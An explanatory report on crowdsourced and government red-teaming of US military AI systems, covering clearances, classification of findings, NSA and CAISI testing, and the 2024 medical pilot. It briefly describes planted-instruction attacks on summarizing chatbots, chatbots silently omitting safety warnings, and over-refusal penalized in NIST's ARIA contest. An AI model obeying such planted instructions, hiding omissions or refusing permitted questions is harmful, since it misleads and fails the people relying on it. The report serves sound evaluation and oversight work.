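# Crowdsourced outside testing of AI systems meant for defense use

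## What outside testing is and which military AI systems it concerns

Crowdsourced outside testing of military AI means inviting many people from outside a system's development team to look for its flaws before armed forces depend on it. Most of the public record comes from the US Department of Defense. A 2025 executive order also calls it the Department of War, though formally changing the name would require an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

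Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws before others do. The name comes from war games in which a "red" team played the enemy, and armies usually gave the job to a small, fixed group of experts. Crowdsourced testing gives the same job to many people who answer an open or semi-open call. Some schemes pay testers a bounty for each report that the organizers accept, or for the best reports. An accepted report counts as a finding.

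An outside tester is someone who neither built the system nor works for the office that is buying it. An Army nurse who tries out a chatbot that a Pentagon technology office may buy is therefore an outside tester, even though the nurse and the office are in the same department. Outside testing is not always crowdsourced. When the National Security Agency probes a model before the military adopts it, its specialists are doing a form of red-teaming, but nobody recruited them through an open call.

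Military red teams have existed for decades. Paid public testing began in 2016, when the Department of Defense launched Hack the Pentagon, which rewarded hackers for finding flaws in its public websites. In 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas, spent a weekend trying to make commercial chatbots misbehave. In 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) ran two exercises, a bounty for finding biased chatbot answers and a pilot on chatbots in military medicine.

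Outside testing changed considerably when it moved from websites to chatbots. A security flaw in a website is usually a specific mistake in the code, which an engineer can reproduce, patch and test again. A chatbot may answer one phrasing of a question badly and another well, or give both good and bad answers to the same phrasing on different tries, and often there is no single line of code to fix.

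### Three questions a test can answer

People use "red-teaming" for at least three different inquiries, and a good deal of confusion about results comes from mixing them up.

Outside testing can check whether an attacker could misuse a system. For example, a foreign intelligence service might plant a hidden instruction in a document that a staff officer later asks a chatbot to summarize. If the chatbot follows the instruction and leaves out a paragraph, the attack has worked. Even one successful attack in testing is an important finding, because a real attacker needs only one way in. People with a hacker's habits tend to be good at finding it.

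One question is whether the system makes mistakes in ordinary use, with no enemy involved. For example, a logistics clerk asks how many spare rotors a unit holds, and the model confidently gives a wrong number. Language models are already known to do this sometimes, so one more example adds little. A buyer wants to know how often it happens, on which tasks, and whether the clerk would notice. Finding out requires a sample of the questions clerks really ask, not a collection of the worst answers testers could provoke.

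A single answer seldom shows whether a system treats people unfairly. The tester has to change one detail of the question, such as the sex or ethnicity of the service member, keep everything else the same, and see whether the advice changes. Since answers also vary by chance, one pair of differing replies is weak evidence, and the tester needs to repeat the comparison.

One exercise can cover all three, and the same bad answer may matter for more than one. A model that resists every attack may still get the rotors wrong, and one with a low error rate may still obey a planted instruction. Readers therefore learn very little from an announcement that outsiders "red-teamed" a system until they know which of these things the testers were looking for.

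### What the network levels mean

Where a military model runs decides who can test it, so the levels need some explanation.

Unclassified information is everything the government has not formally declared secret. Some of it, such as press releases, is open to anyone. The government keeps some of it from the public, such as personnel files or a contractor's technical drawings, and labels this controlled unclassified information. Information is classified when an authorized official judges that its release would damage national security. The main grades for classified networks are secret and top secret. Special access programs require separate admission, even for people with a top secret clearance.

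The department rates the computing environments that hold such data by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest rating for sensitive but unclassified data, Vincent explains. Level 6 handles secret data. Level 7 is a "semi-official" term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

| Kind of information | Rating or network | AI documented there |
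|---|---|---|
| Public | The open internet | Commercial chatbots |
| Controlled unclassified | Impact Level 5 | GenAI.mil, with Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok |
| Secret | Impact Level 6; the network known as SIPR | Covered by the May 2026 agreements |
| Top secret and special access | "Impact Level 7"; the network known as JWICS and special access systems | Covered by the May 2026 agreements |

An Impact Level describes how well an environment protects data. A Level 5 rating doesn't measure whether the answers of a model running there are correct or fair. The hardware can also differ between levels. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the department can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data, as Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

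### The portal for unclassified work

GenAI.mil, a web portal for controlled unclassified work, is the system most military users encounter. The War Department (2025) opened it on 9 December 2025 with only Google's Gemini for Government. On 31 August 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that this lets users get "a first, second and third opinion".

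ChatGPT Mil is a special version of ChatGPT. A defense official explained in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that the department had it built in an environment separate from the commercial product because controlled information may not go into a commercial model. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom product with safeguards in both the model and the platform, and OpenAI promises not to train its public models on the military's data. Neither account establishes how much ChatGPT Mil's answers differ from those of the public ChatGPT, which matters a lot because outsiders can usually try only the public version.

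The intended uses are mostly office work. The War Department's *Department of War Launches OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration, and officials on both sides told Nextgov that they do not want the portal's models used in combat. That makes some failures less frightening, but they can still do harm. For example, a wrong figure in a logistics plan can strand a unit.

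Use has grown very fast. Mazol said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration, many of them on models the department had built. By 22 September 2026, he said, 1.7 million of about 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that weekly figure, also citing a senior official. The two figures conflict because Mazol's is smaller even though it counts everyone who had ever used the portal. Even by his figure, more than half the workforce has tried it.

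The official count of "agents" also needs careful reading. An agent usually means a model that carries out a chain of steps with some independence, whereas a chatbot only replies. In May 2026 the War Department said the portal's users had created hundreds of thousands of agents. But Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official with access who complained in September that the portal offered no way to connect other software and that "I can't build agents" there. The official count may include things as simple as saved sets of instructions, or access may differ between users. A tester would want to know which, because an attacker could do much more with a model that can send mail or change a file than with one that only chats.

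### Models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put commercial AI on its secret and more highly classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the others. According to Breaking Defense, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the group was a mixture of open-source providers, makers of proprietary models, and infrastructure firms such as Microsoft and Amazon.

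The announcement also did not mean the models had been deployed. Some of the companies were still settling details, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear when the models would arrive and what the department would do with them. In late September, Mazol still described the expansion of frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) to the secret and top secret networks and to special access programs as something yet to come.

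At least two vendors' models had reached classified work by then. Anthropic, whose Claude was the first such model on those networks, is missing from the May list because of a dispute over contract terms, and the department has been replacing it. According to Vincent, Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. There has been no public confirmation that the rest has moved. Michael also said that military users had already tried Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT in a system called Maven. For most of the other companies, the public evidence shows only an agreement.

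Michael wants several vendors because, he says, the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". Buying this way is sensible, but it complicates testing. A careful exercise takes months to plan and judge, and the model on offer may be a different one by the time the results are out.

### Maven and target recognition

Military target recognition software takes in images or other sensor data and marks what it classifies as a vehicle, a launcher or a building. It can miss a real target or raise a false alarm, and an enemy can try to provoke either mistake with camouflage and decoys. Unlike a chatbot, which people can test by typing questions, this software must be tested with imagery, by someone who knows what was really on the ground and has some idea of what the sensor sees in rain or at a bad angle. Both CDAO exercises of 2024 dealt with chatbots, so they offer very little evidence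 about this kind of system.

The best-known program in this area is Maven, which began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. It is now the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Mazol said its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, during the conflict with Iran. The Marine Corps has since widened its access under an expanded license that took effect on 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

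Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that conflict, or about 340 a day, Harper reports. That figure shows the pace of the strikes, but not how many of the targets were the right ones. Language models now run inside Maven too, so the same officer can see a chatbot's summary and an image classifier's label. Testing each part separately could miss a mistake that arises when the officer reads one as confirmation of the other.

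### The renamed office

The CDAO, the office behind the crowdsourced tests, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, following a presidential instruction to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the federal government. Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). Existing programs are to continue uninterrupted, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), whose account of the announcement names Maven but does not mention crowdsourced testing.

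Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the website changed along with the office's name, and that experts have urged the office to share more with the public, as the CDAO used to do. This is a concern for outside testing because people who did not take part in an exercise can judge it only by what its sponsor publishes.

### From a tester's discovery to a purchase

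Suppose a volunteer asks a chatbot to shorten a long maintenance order and notices that it leaves out the safety warnings without saying so. Her discovery has to get through six stages before it can change anything for a mechanic on an air base.

The tester first needs access to a model, which on a secret network requires a clearance and an official reason to be there. Someone must then run an exercise that gives her a task, enough time, and a way to record what she did. Afterward, the organizers judge whether the missing warnings are a real flaw, how serious it is, and whether other people have already reported it.

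The organizers then want to use the accepted reports to infer what flaws nobody reported, which is much harder to know. They also need to know whether the findings apply to the fielded system, meaning the model as military users run it, with its own settings, documents and connected tools. The tester probably tried a public model or an early version. The military's version may keep the warnings that the tested model dropped, or it may drop them more often because the real orders are longer.

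The last stage is purchase. A bill that two senators introduced in October 2026 would require the largest AI contractors to report material vulnerabilities in their models to the department within seven days (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Whether a contractor or a volunteer reports the vulnerability, an official with authority over the contract must still read the report and decide whether to refuse the model, require a fix, restrict what mechanics may use it for, or sign the contract anyway.

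## Who may test, and what secrecy rules keep from them

The volunteer who noticed the missing safety warnings can run her test on a public chatbot with an invented maintenance order and post the result online. To repeat it on the version that mechanics use, she would need an account on a military network, and also a security clearance if the real orders are secret. The table shows what different groups can usually access in the United States and what they may tell the public afterward. Each exercise sets its own terms, so every row has exceptions.

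| Testers | What they can usually touch | What they may usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Public chatbots, and open-weight models (which people can download and run themselves) | Almost anything, within the vendor's terms of use |
| Residents of the country | The same, plus systems that the ministry opens for a bounty | Whatever the organizers agree to release |
| Vetted and invited researchers | An isolated copy or an unreleased version, with invented data | Results that the developer or the ministry has reviewed |
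| The ministry's own staff from other offices | Unclassified military systems with their real settings; classified ones if they have a clearance and a reason | Only what passes an official review before publication |
| Cleared contractors | The real configuration and classified data, within the limits of a contract | Normally nothing without written approval |
| Government test bodies | Unreleased models; the real configuration and classified data if their staff have clearances | Whatever their superiors allow |

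Testers with more access have less freedom to publish. Those who test the model soldiers use mostly have to keep quiet about it, and the testers who can write freely are working with a model that no soldier uses.

Secrecy explains only some of the limits on who may test. Hack the Pentagon admitted only people who could legally work in the United States, a rule that makes it easier to pay testers but does little to show whether they can keep a secret. The public cannot use the unclassified GenAI.mil portal because they lack accounts, not because they lack clearances.

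That makes the ministry's own staff more valuable as testers than they might seem. Many already use the portal for real tasks, with its real settings. But permission to use a system doesn't include permission to attack it. A clerk who plants hidden instructions in documents on a live government network without permission is more likely to be disciplined than paid a bounty. An organized exercise solves this by giving staff permission, as the 2024 military medicine pilot did for clinicians and analysts from the military health system.

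### Clearance, step by step

A person can apply for a US security clearance only if an employer with classified work sponsors them. A company needs its own clearance before it can sponsor anyone.

A facility clearance is an official decision that a firm, as an organization, may handle classified information. A government office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the firm for a particular piece of work that requires access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines who owns and controls the firm, including any foreign investors, and the senior managers go through clearance themselves. A firm that will keep classified material on its premises also needs approved storage and computers. These rules are difficult for a small red-teaming company because it needs classified work to get the clearance, and customers with classified work prefer firms that already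 have one.

The tester fills in a long questionnaire about her past jobs, addresses, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check her answers against records and may talk to people who know her. An adjudicator then decides whether the government can trust her with secrets. If the adjudicator approves her, she signs a lifelong nondisclosure agreement.

Even a tester with a security clearance can't browse classified information freely. Whoever holds the information must judge that she needs it for an assigned task, a condition known as need to know. A red-teamer with a top secret clearance and a contract to test a logistics chatbot, for example, has no right to look at the targeting data in Maven.

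All this takes months. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), a progress report from the body that oversees vetting reform, reports the fastest background investigations in over a decade, averaging 44 days for a secret clearance and 57 for top secret among the fastest 90 percent of cases. The council's earlier *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) reports about 117,000 pending cases at DCSA, down 56 percent since January 2025.

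Contractors have seen little of this improvement, because the investigation is only the middle of the process. ClearanceJobs (2026), a job site for cleared workers, reported that between the first and third quarters of fiscal 2026, the whole process for contractors' employees went from 156 to 197 days for secret clearances and from 227 to 243 days for top secret. Adjudication, in which an official reads the completed file and decides whether to grant the clearance, accounted for 117 of the 197 days and 126 of the 243.

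At that pace, someone who applied for a top secret clearance on 1 May 2026, when the department announced its agreements for classified networks, could expect an answer around 30 December. If Emil Michael is right that the leading model changes every month, it would have changed about eight times by then.

These figures may not be accurate to the day. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found serious reliability problems in the data that agencies submit on vetting (*Actions Needed to Address Significant Data Reliability Issues That Impact Oversight*, 2025).

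About 5.5 million people were eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal 2026, up from 4.6 million in fiscal 2021, according to ClearanceJobs, which drew on official data. That total includes people who aren't working in a cleared job and so can't currently open classified files. It also combines all clearance levels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016) reports an older official count, in which 1.36 million of roughly 4.2 million cleared people held top secret clearances. If the share is still about a third, fewer than two million people could work on a top secret system even in principle.

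A few hundred testers would be a tiny fraction of that pool, so the clearance requirement doesn't rule out a crowd. Need to know is the harder obstacle, because a volunteer who answers an open call has no assigned task. An office could get around this by posting the call on the secret network and making participation an assigned task for anyone it accepts. The result would be semi-open testing by a large group of people who already had access to that network.

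### The testers whom the filter removes

Only US citizens can hold a regular clearance. A foreign national with a rare skill can sometimes get limited access, up to the secret level, when no cleared citizen can do the job. The citizenship requirement excludes much of the field, because many machine learning students and engineers in the United States are foreign nationals, as are nearly all the hobbyists who break chatbots from other countries. An allied officer may have a clearance from her own country, but she sees only what the United States has agreed to release to that country.

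Adjudicators also look at close relatives abroad, unpaid debts, illegal drugs, and past break-ins to computer systems. These are sensible concerns about anyone who will handle secrets, but they count against some people a red team would want. Adjudicators would question a hacker who learned the trade at seventeen by breaking into other people's servers. They would also question a native Farsi speaker whose parents live in Tehran, although she might be the first to notice that a model resists a planted instruction in English but follows the same instruction in Farsi.

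Some people who could get a security clearance don't want one. Academics depend on publishing for their careers, and a lifelong duty to let officials review anything they write that touches on the classified work is a heavy obligation to accept for a few weeks of testing.

The testers who remain after screening are often very good. Many have served in the military or worked in intelligence, and they know what a real maintenance order looks like, while outsiders have to guess. But the argument for crowdsourcing is that people with different backgrounds try different things, and screening that selects for similar backgrounds reduces that variety more than the drop in the number of testers suggests.

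### How a finding becomes classified

A tester who never handles classified information can still produce it. Hundreds of officials in the department have the authority to make the initial decision that a type of information needs protection. They record these decisions in a classification guide, which lists the sensitive facts about a program and the level that applies to each. Everyone else in the program marks documents according to the guide.

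Suppose a guide for a maintenance chatbot lists "conditions under which the model omits safety content" as secret. A volunteer reports an omission of this kind, and the organizers see it too when they rerun her prompts on the fielded version. They now have to mark their result secret, even though she found the behavior with a public chatbot.

Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which sets the basic rules on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Unless a tester has signed an agreement with the organizers, she may therefore keep telling people what she noted about the public chatbot's behavior. The confirmation that the military's version behaves the same way is secret, though that is what a mechanic's family would want to know.

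The 2009 order allows officials to classify weaknesses in systems that matter to national security, but it forbids them to classify anything to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. An outsider who hears that a result is secret can't tell why officials classified it.

Several harmless pieces of information can also become secret when combined, which officials call classification by aggregation. For example, a test might find that the chatbot drops warnings from orders longer than twenty pages. A press release might name the helicopter unit that uses the chatbot, and a contract notice might mention that the order for replacing a rotor runs to thirty pages. From all three, an enemy could work out which repair, on which aircraft, mechanics may be doing without the warnings.

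Task Force Lima, which the department set up in August 2023 to study generative AI, named aggregation as a problem that needs more research. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* mentions it only briefly, in connection with the use of generative AI. A chatbot that reads thousands of harmless documents, for example, might assemble a secret that nobody had written down. Collections of test findings raise the same problem. A few scattered examples are easy to publish, but a complete, well-organized catalog of a fielded model's failures would be far more useful to researchers, and officials would have a far better reason to keep it secret.

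The task force also worried about "inadvertent spills", in which employees type sensitive details into commercial chatbots. This affects testing because an officer may not be allowed to type her most realistic test question into a public model.

Officials also often misclassify information. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes an August 2026 notice to industry that listed problems including archaic software, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Over-classification can keep a warning from people who need it. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed to military coalitions, where allies may never receive information that a partner has over-classified.

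In October, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an AI system for classification within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. The department might then rely on one AI system to determine whether the flaws of another are secret. Wallin worries that automation could spread misclassifications faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from items the department had released one at a time (the aggregation problem).

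### Reports go up, and explanations rarely come back

Moving a file from an unclassified network to a secret one is fairly routine, but moving one the other way requires someone to check that it contains no secrets. The person who approves the transfer is responsible if it does contain any.

An office can copy a volunteer's report onto a secret network, run her prompts against the fielded model and learn whether it fails. To tell her the result, staff must write a version without secrets and get it approved. They get little reward for doing so, and saying nothing avoids any risk of a leak. She may hear nothing whether the engineers fixed the flaw, couldn't reproduce it, or reproduced it and decided it didn't matter. Without that feedback, she doesn't know what to try next and may spend the next exercise sending more reports of a kind the office has already discarded.

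Secrecy rules can also keep test results from the companies that build the models, which have a stronger claim to an explanation than volunteer testers do. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, with officials to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The Breaking Defense article *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) points out that developers may never learn how their own models scored. It quotes Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objecting that the government applies its label through a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

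### The NSA and the voluntary program of 2026

That executive order is also the basis for the main alternative to a crowd, which is to use government testers who already have clearances and get special access to the models. The central role went to the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Department of Defense that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

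Trump gave officials 60 days to build the classified benchmark and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", with the NSA's director making that determination. In the same 60 days, they had to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Breaking Defense describes them as coming before publication, which can be later. A previous draft had allowed 90 days, and Trump rejected it a few hours before he was due to sign.

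The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had warned that classifying the process would let the government widen or narrow its review without telling anyone.

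Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, that could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, or getting it for security testing of classified networks. Only some of these would show how a model behaves in the configuration that military users have. Kosiba didn't name the companies involved or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system.

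VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The June order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, so if VandeHei is right, the voluntary program has gained some force in practice. He doesn't name the models or give the reasons, and outsiders can't tell whether any of them was intended for a military user.

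The program's benchmark measures only how much a model could help someone break into computers, so the result doesn't show whether the model makes mistakes in ordinary use or treats people unfairly.

Defense One reports that the program excludes open-weight models. This matters to the department because its May agreements included open-source providers. Outsiders are best able to test open-weight models because they can download one and test it for as long as they like, although they still won't have the military's settings or documents.

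### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Until 2026 the government also had a testing body that published its work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 several large companies agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. It was to look at cybersecurity, misuse and other national security risks but would have no power to block a release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

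Even then, CAISI's position was weak. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told ABC 17 News that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies.

According to reports in June, the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its results. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of Republican Senator Ted Budd, asked the White House to reverse course. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and argued that open results help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe products. He cited CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which show that the center could publish useful security findings. They are weaker evidence that it would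 have published equally damaging findings about a model the Pentagon was buying, since the government had good reason to publicize a Chinese competitor's flaws.

By November the center had still not resumed publishing and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report of plans to move three senior officials there. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence, while critics fear politics could soften its conclusions.

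### What privileged access gains and loses

The best argument for closed testing is that some questions are too dangerous to put to a crowd. VandeHei reports that at least three AI companies privately told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The government asked the companies to pause that work. An open contest on the same question would have invited anyone to work on it, including the intelligence services the NSA worries about.

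Unlike volunteers, government testers can also use real secret documents, see how a model behaves with the tools connected to it on a classified network, and compare an attack with what foreign agencies are doing. The NSA makes roughly this case for its security center, citing its knowledge of threats and its technical talent. VandeHei goes further and calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills to red-team top models. That may be true, but the public has no results to check it against.

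The argument that secrecy prevents leaks is weaker than it sounds, because even the NSA has lost control of secret hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in 2017, and other attackers soon used them around the world. A secret list of ways to defeat the military's AI models would also be a very attractive target for theft.

Closed testing also depends on the goodwill of the companies and the rest of the government. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls. The agency is also a customer for these models and wants to start using them quickly. Even if its testers are honest, they work for an organization that would like the models to pass.

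Outside checking is the hardest thing to replace when testing is secret. Thousands of people can try the same prompt on a public chatbot and point out that a volunteer exaggerated a flaw. But if a small classified team misses a flaw or tests the wrong version, the mistake can go unnoticed until a user runs into it. Outsiders must take much of a secret test's results on faith, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

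It is getting harder to find out who is responsible. Vincent found that the leadership page of the renamed CDAO now lists only two positions, and spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven. A volunteer who discovered something alarming about Maven would have trouble learning whom to tell.

Budd proposed keeping both kinds of testing. The NSA would do the work that has to stay secret, and CAISI would work alongside it and publish what it could. That seems right, and it would cost very little by military standards. It would also give outsiders results to compare with their own, which they haven't had since CAISI stopped publishing.

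## How an exercise is set up and run

In autumn 2024 the CDAO asked military health workers to look for flaws in three popular language models. The exercise was a pilot for the office's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program (CAIRT), and the CDAO (2025) announced the results on 2 January 2025. Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI, ran the exercise with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the department's health record systems.

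### From the invitation to 800 reports

Clinicians and analysts in the Military Health System could volunteer for the pilot after the organizers announced it, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*. Over 200 people from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services took part. A call for volunteers probably attracts people who already enjoy experimenting with chatbots, or already distrust them, more than busy doctors who will later skim AI summaries between patients. The spokesperson said the team had designed the exercise to minimize selection bias, but didn't explain how.

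The organizers kept the testers anonymous, which should make it easier for a nurse to report dangerous advice from a tool that her superiors are keen to introduce. They also hid the names of the models. A tester who knows that an answer comes from a famous company's product may judge it more kindly or more harshly. When DefenseScoop asked which models were used, the spokesperson replied that the names were masked to prevent bias during the evaluation. That is a good reason to hide the names from testers, but it no longer applied once they had finished.

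The testers tried the models in two possible uses: summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. A tester can check a summary against the full note and see, for example, that it has dropped a penicillin allergy. The chatbot's advice has no original text to check against, so the tester has to rely on her own medical knowledge, and two doctors may disagree about whether an answer is wrong.

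For both uses, the testers worked with fictional cases, such as an invented patient's record, instead of real patient data. This protected patients' privacy but made the exercise somewhat less realistic.

By the end, the organizers had over 800 reports, or roughly four per tester. The CDAO called them "findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases". It didn't say whether anyone had checked them, so some may be reports that a careful reviewer would have rejected. The spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the results included demographic bias but shared little else. As an example of such bias, a model trained mostly on records of healthy young men might give worse advice about a retired colonel in her seventies.

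Seileen Mullen, then the acting assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, said in the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) that the results would play "a crucial role" in shaping policy. They could influence many projects, since her office had counted over 120 active AI projects in military medicine at the start of 2024. The CDAO also promised benchmark datasets and a playbook for other offices.

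### What the public did not learn

*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) still described the study as unpublished in November 2025, more than ten months after the announcement. Neither the CDAO nor its spokesperson had disclosed:

- the names and versions of the models, without which nobody can check whether the military now uses one of them
- the number of conversations (800 bad answers in 2,000 conversations would be alarming, and the same 800 in 100,000 much less so)
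- how the reports divided among the three models and the two uses, although the exercise compared the models
- how serious the flaws were, since a missed allergy and a clumsy sentence might each count as one report
- how many testers had reported the same flaw

Publishing this information would not have compromised any patient's privacy, because the patients were fictional. A list of prompts that reliably produce harmful advice could help someone misuse a chatbot, but that risk does not justify withholding the number of conversations.

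A civilian exercise on the same subject shows how much organizers can publish. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to stress-test ChatGPT with realistic clinical cases. They ran the resulting 376 different prompts on four versions of the model, and six medically trained reviewers rechecked the answers. Of the 1,504 answers, 303 (about one in five) were inappropriate. Slightly over half of those contained factual errors, and a third showed bias. For text summarization, one of the military pilot's two uses, 39 of 172 answers were inappropriate.

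These aren't error rates for ordinary use, since the participants were trying to provoke bad answers, and the models are long out of date. But because Chang and colleagues named the versions and kept the prompts, they could compare them with GPT-4o, which came out after the event, on the same prompts. For 81 of the 376 prompts, the oldest version gave an acceptable answer and at least one newer version didn't. That should worry a department that wants to keep switching to the current leading model, since a newer model may have a flaw that the old one didn't.

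The CDAO's testers were also less independent than the word "crowdsourced" suggests. They hadn't built the models, and they were doctors and analysts rather than AI specialists, so they could notice things a developer would miss, but they were still the department's own people. The Defense Health Agency helped run the exercise and supplied some of the testers. If that agency later buys a medical chatbot, its employees will no longer count as outside testers. A clinician at a military hospital has little to do with the agency's contracting staff and has good reasons to want a safe tool. But officials described no way for people outside the department to join, such as a civilian expert on medical AI or a soldier's husband who had received bad advice from a chatbot.

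### An open call, with television spoilers in place of secrets

Humane Intelligence ran two American civilian exercises that same autumn. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes them from the organizers' side. ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) was a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any US resident aged 18 or older could enroll in its online red-teaming contest, and the top scorers were invited to an event at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security.

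| Exercise | Testers | What they tested | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military medicine pilot | Over 200 people from the military health system | Three unnamed language models in two medical uses | A total of over 800 reports, and a mention of demographic bias |
| ARIA red-teaming contest | 457 enrolled US residents | Chatbots in three everyday scenarios | Instructions, questionnaires, annotation totals and sample scores |
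| CAMLIS event | The 30 top scorers from ARIA | Four products that their owners submitted | A short description by the organizers; results only through the press |
| Chang and colleagues | 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals | Four versions of ChatGPT | A labeled set of prompts, with error rates by version and task |

In ARIA's scenarios, testers tried to make a chatbot reveal the ending of a television series, suggest a recipe that broke the user's diet, or give false travel information. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that each of these trivial-sounding scenarios was a stand-in for something NIST couldn't easily test in the open. Recipes represented the risk that a model serves some groups of users worse than others, and travel plans represented the risk that it states falsehoods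 with confidence.

Spoilers stood in for privileged information, such as private data. The program's lead told AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and intelligence, that this included classified information. In both cases, the model must withhold some information from the user while answering every other question normally. Because the test used spoilers, nobody needed a security clearance.

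The rules also penalized excessive caution. A chatbot failed if it gave away the ending, but it also failed if it refused to say which other shows the actors had been in. A military medical exercise needs the same rule, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss blast wounds is useless to an army medic.

The pilot's official report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), counts seven applications from five organizations, while Kennedy and colleagues mention three language models. Several applications may have shared a model, or the contest may have used only some of the applications. The 457 people are those who enrolled, and some may have tested very little.

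ARIA is far better documented than the medicine pilot, because NIST (2025) published its instructions and questionnaires. Red-teamers had to report how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks had taken. Annotators then judged the pilot's 508 conversations. In one set of 741 judgments on whether an application had broken its rules, they couldn't tell in 111 cases. The 800 military reports must have included some hard cases too, since trained people can't always agree even on what counts as a spoiler.

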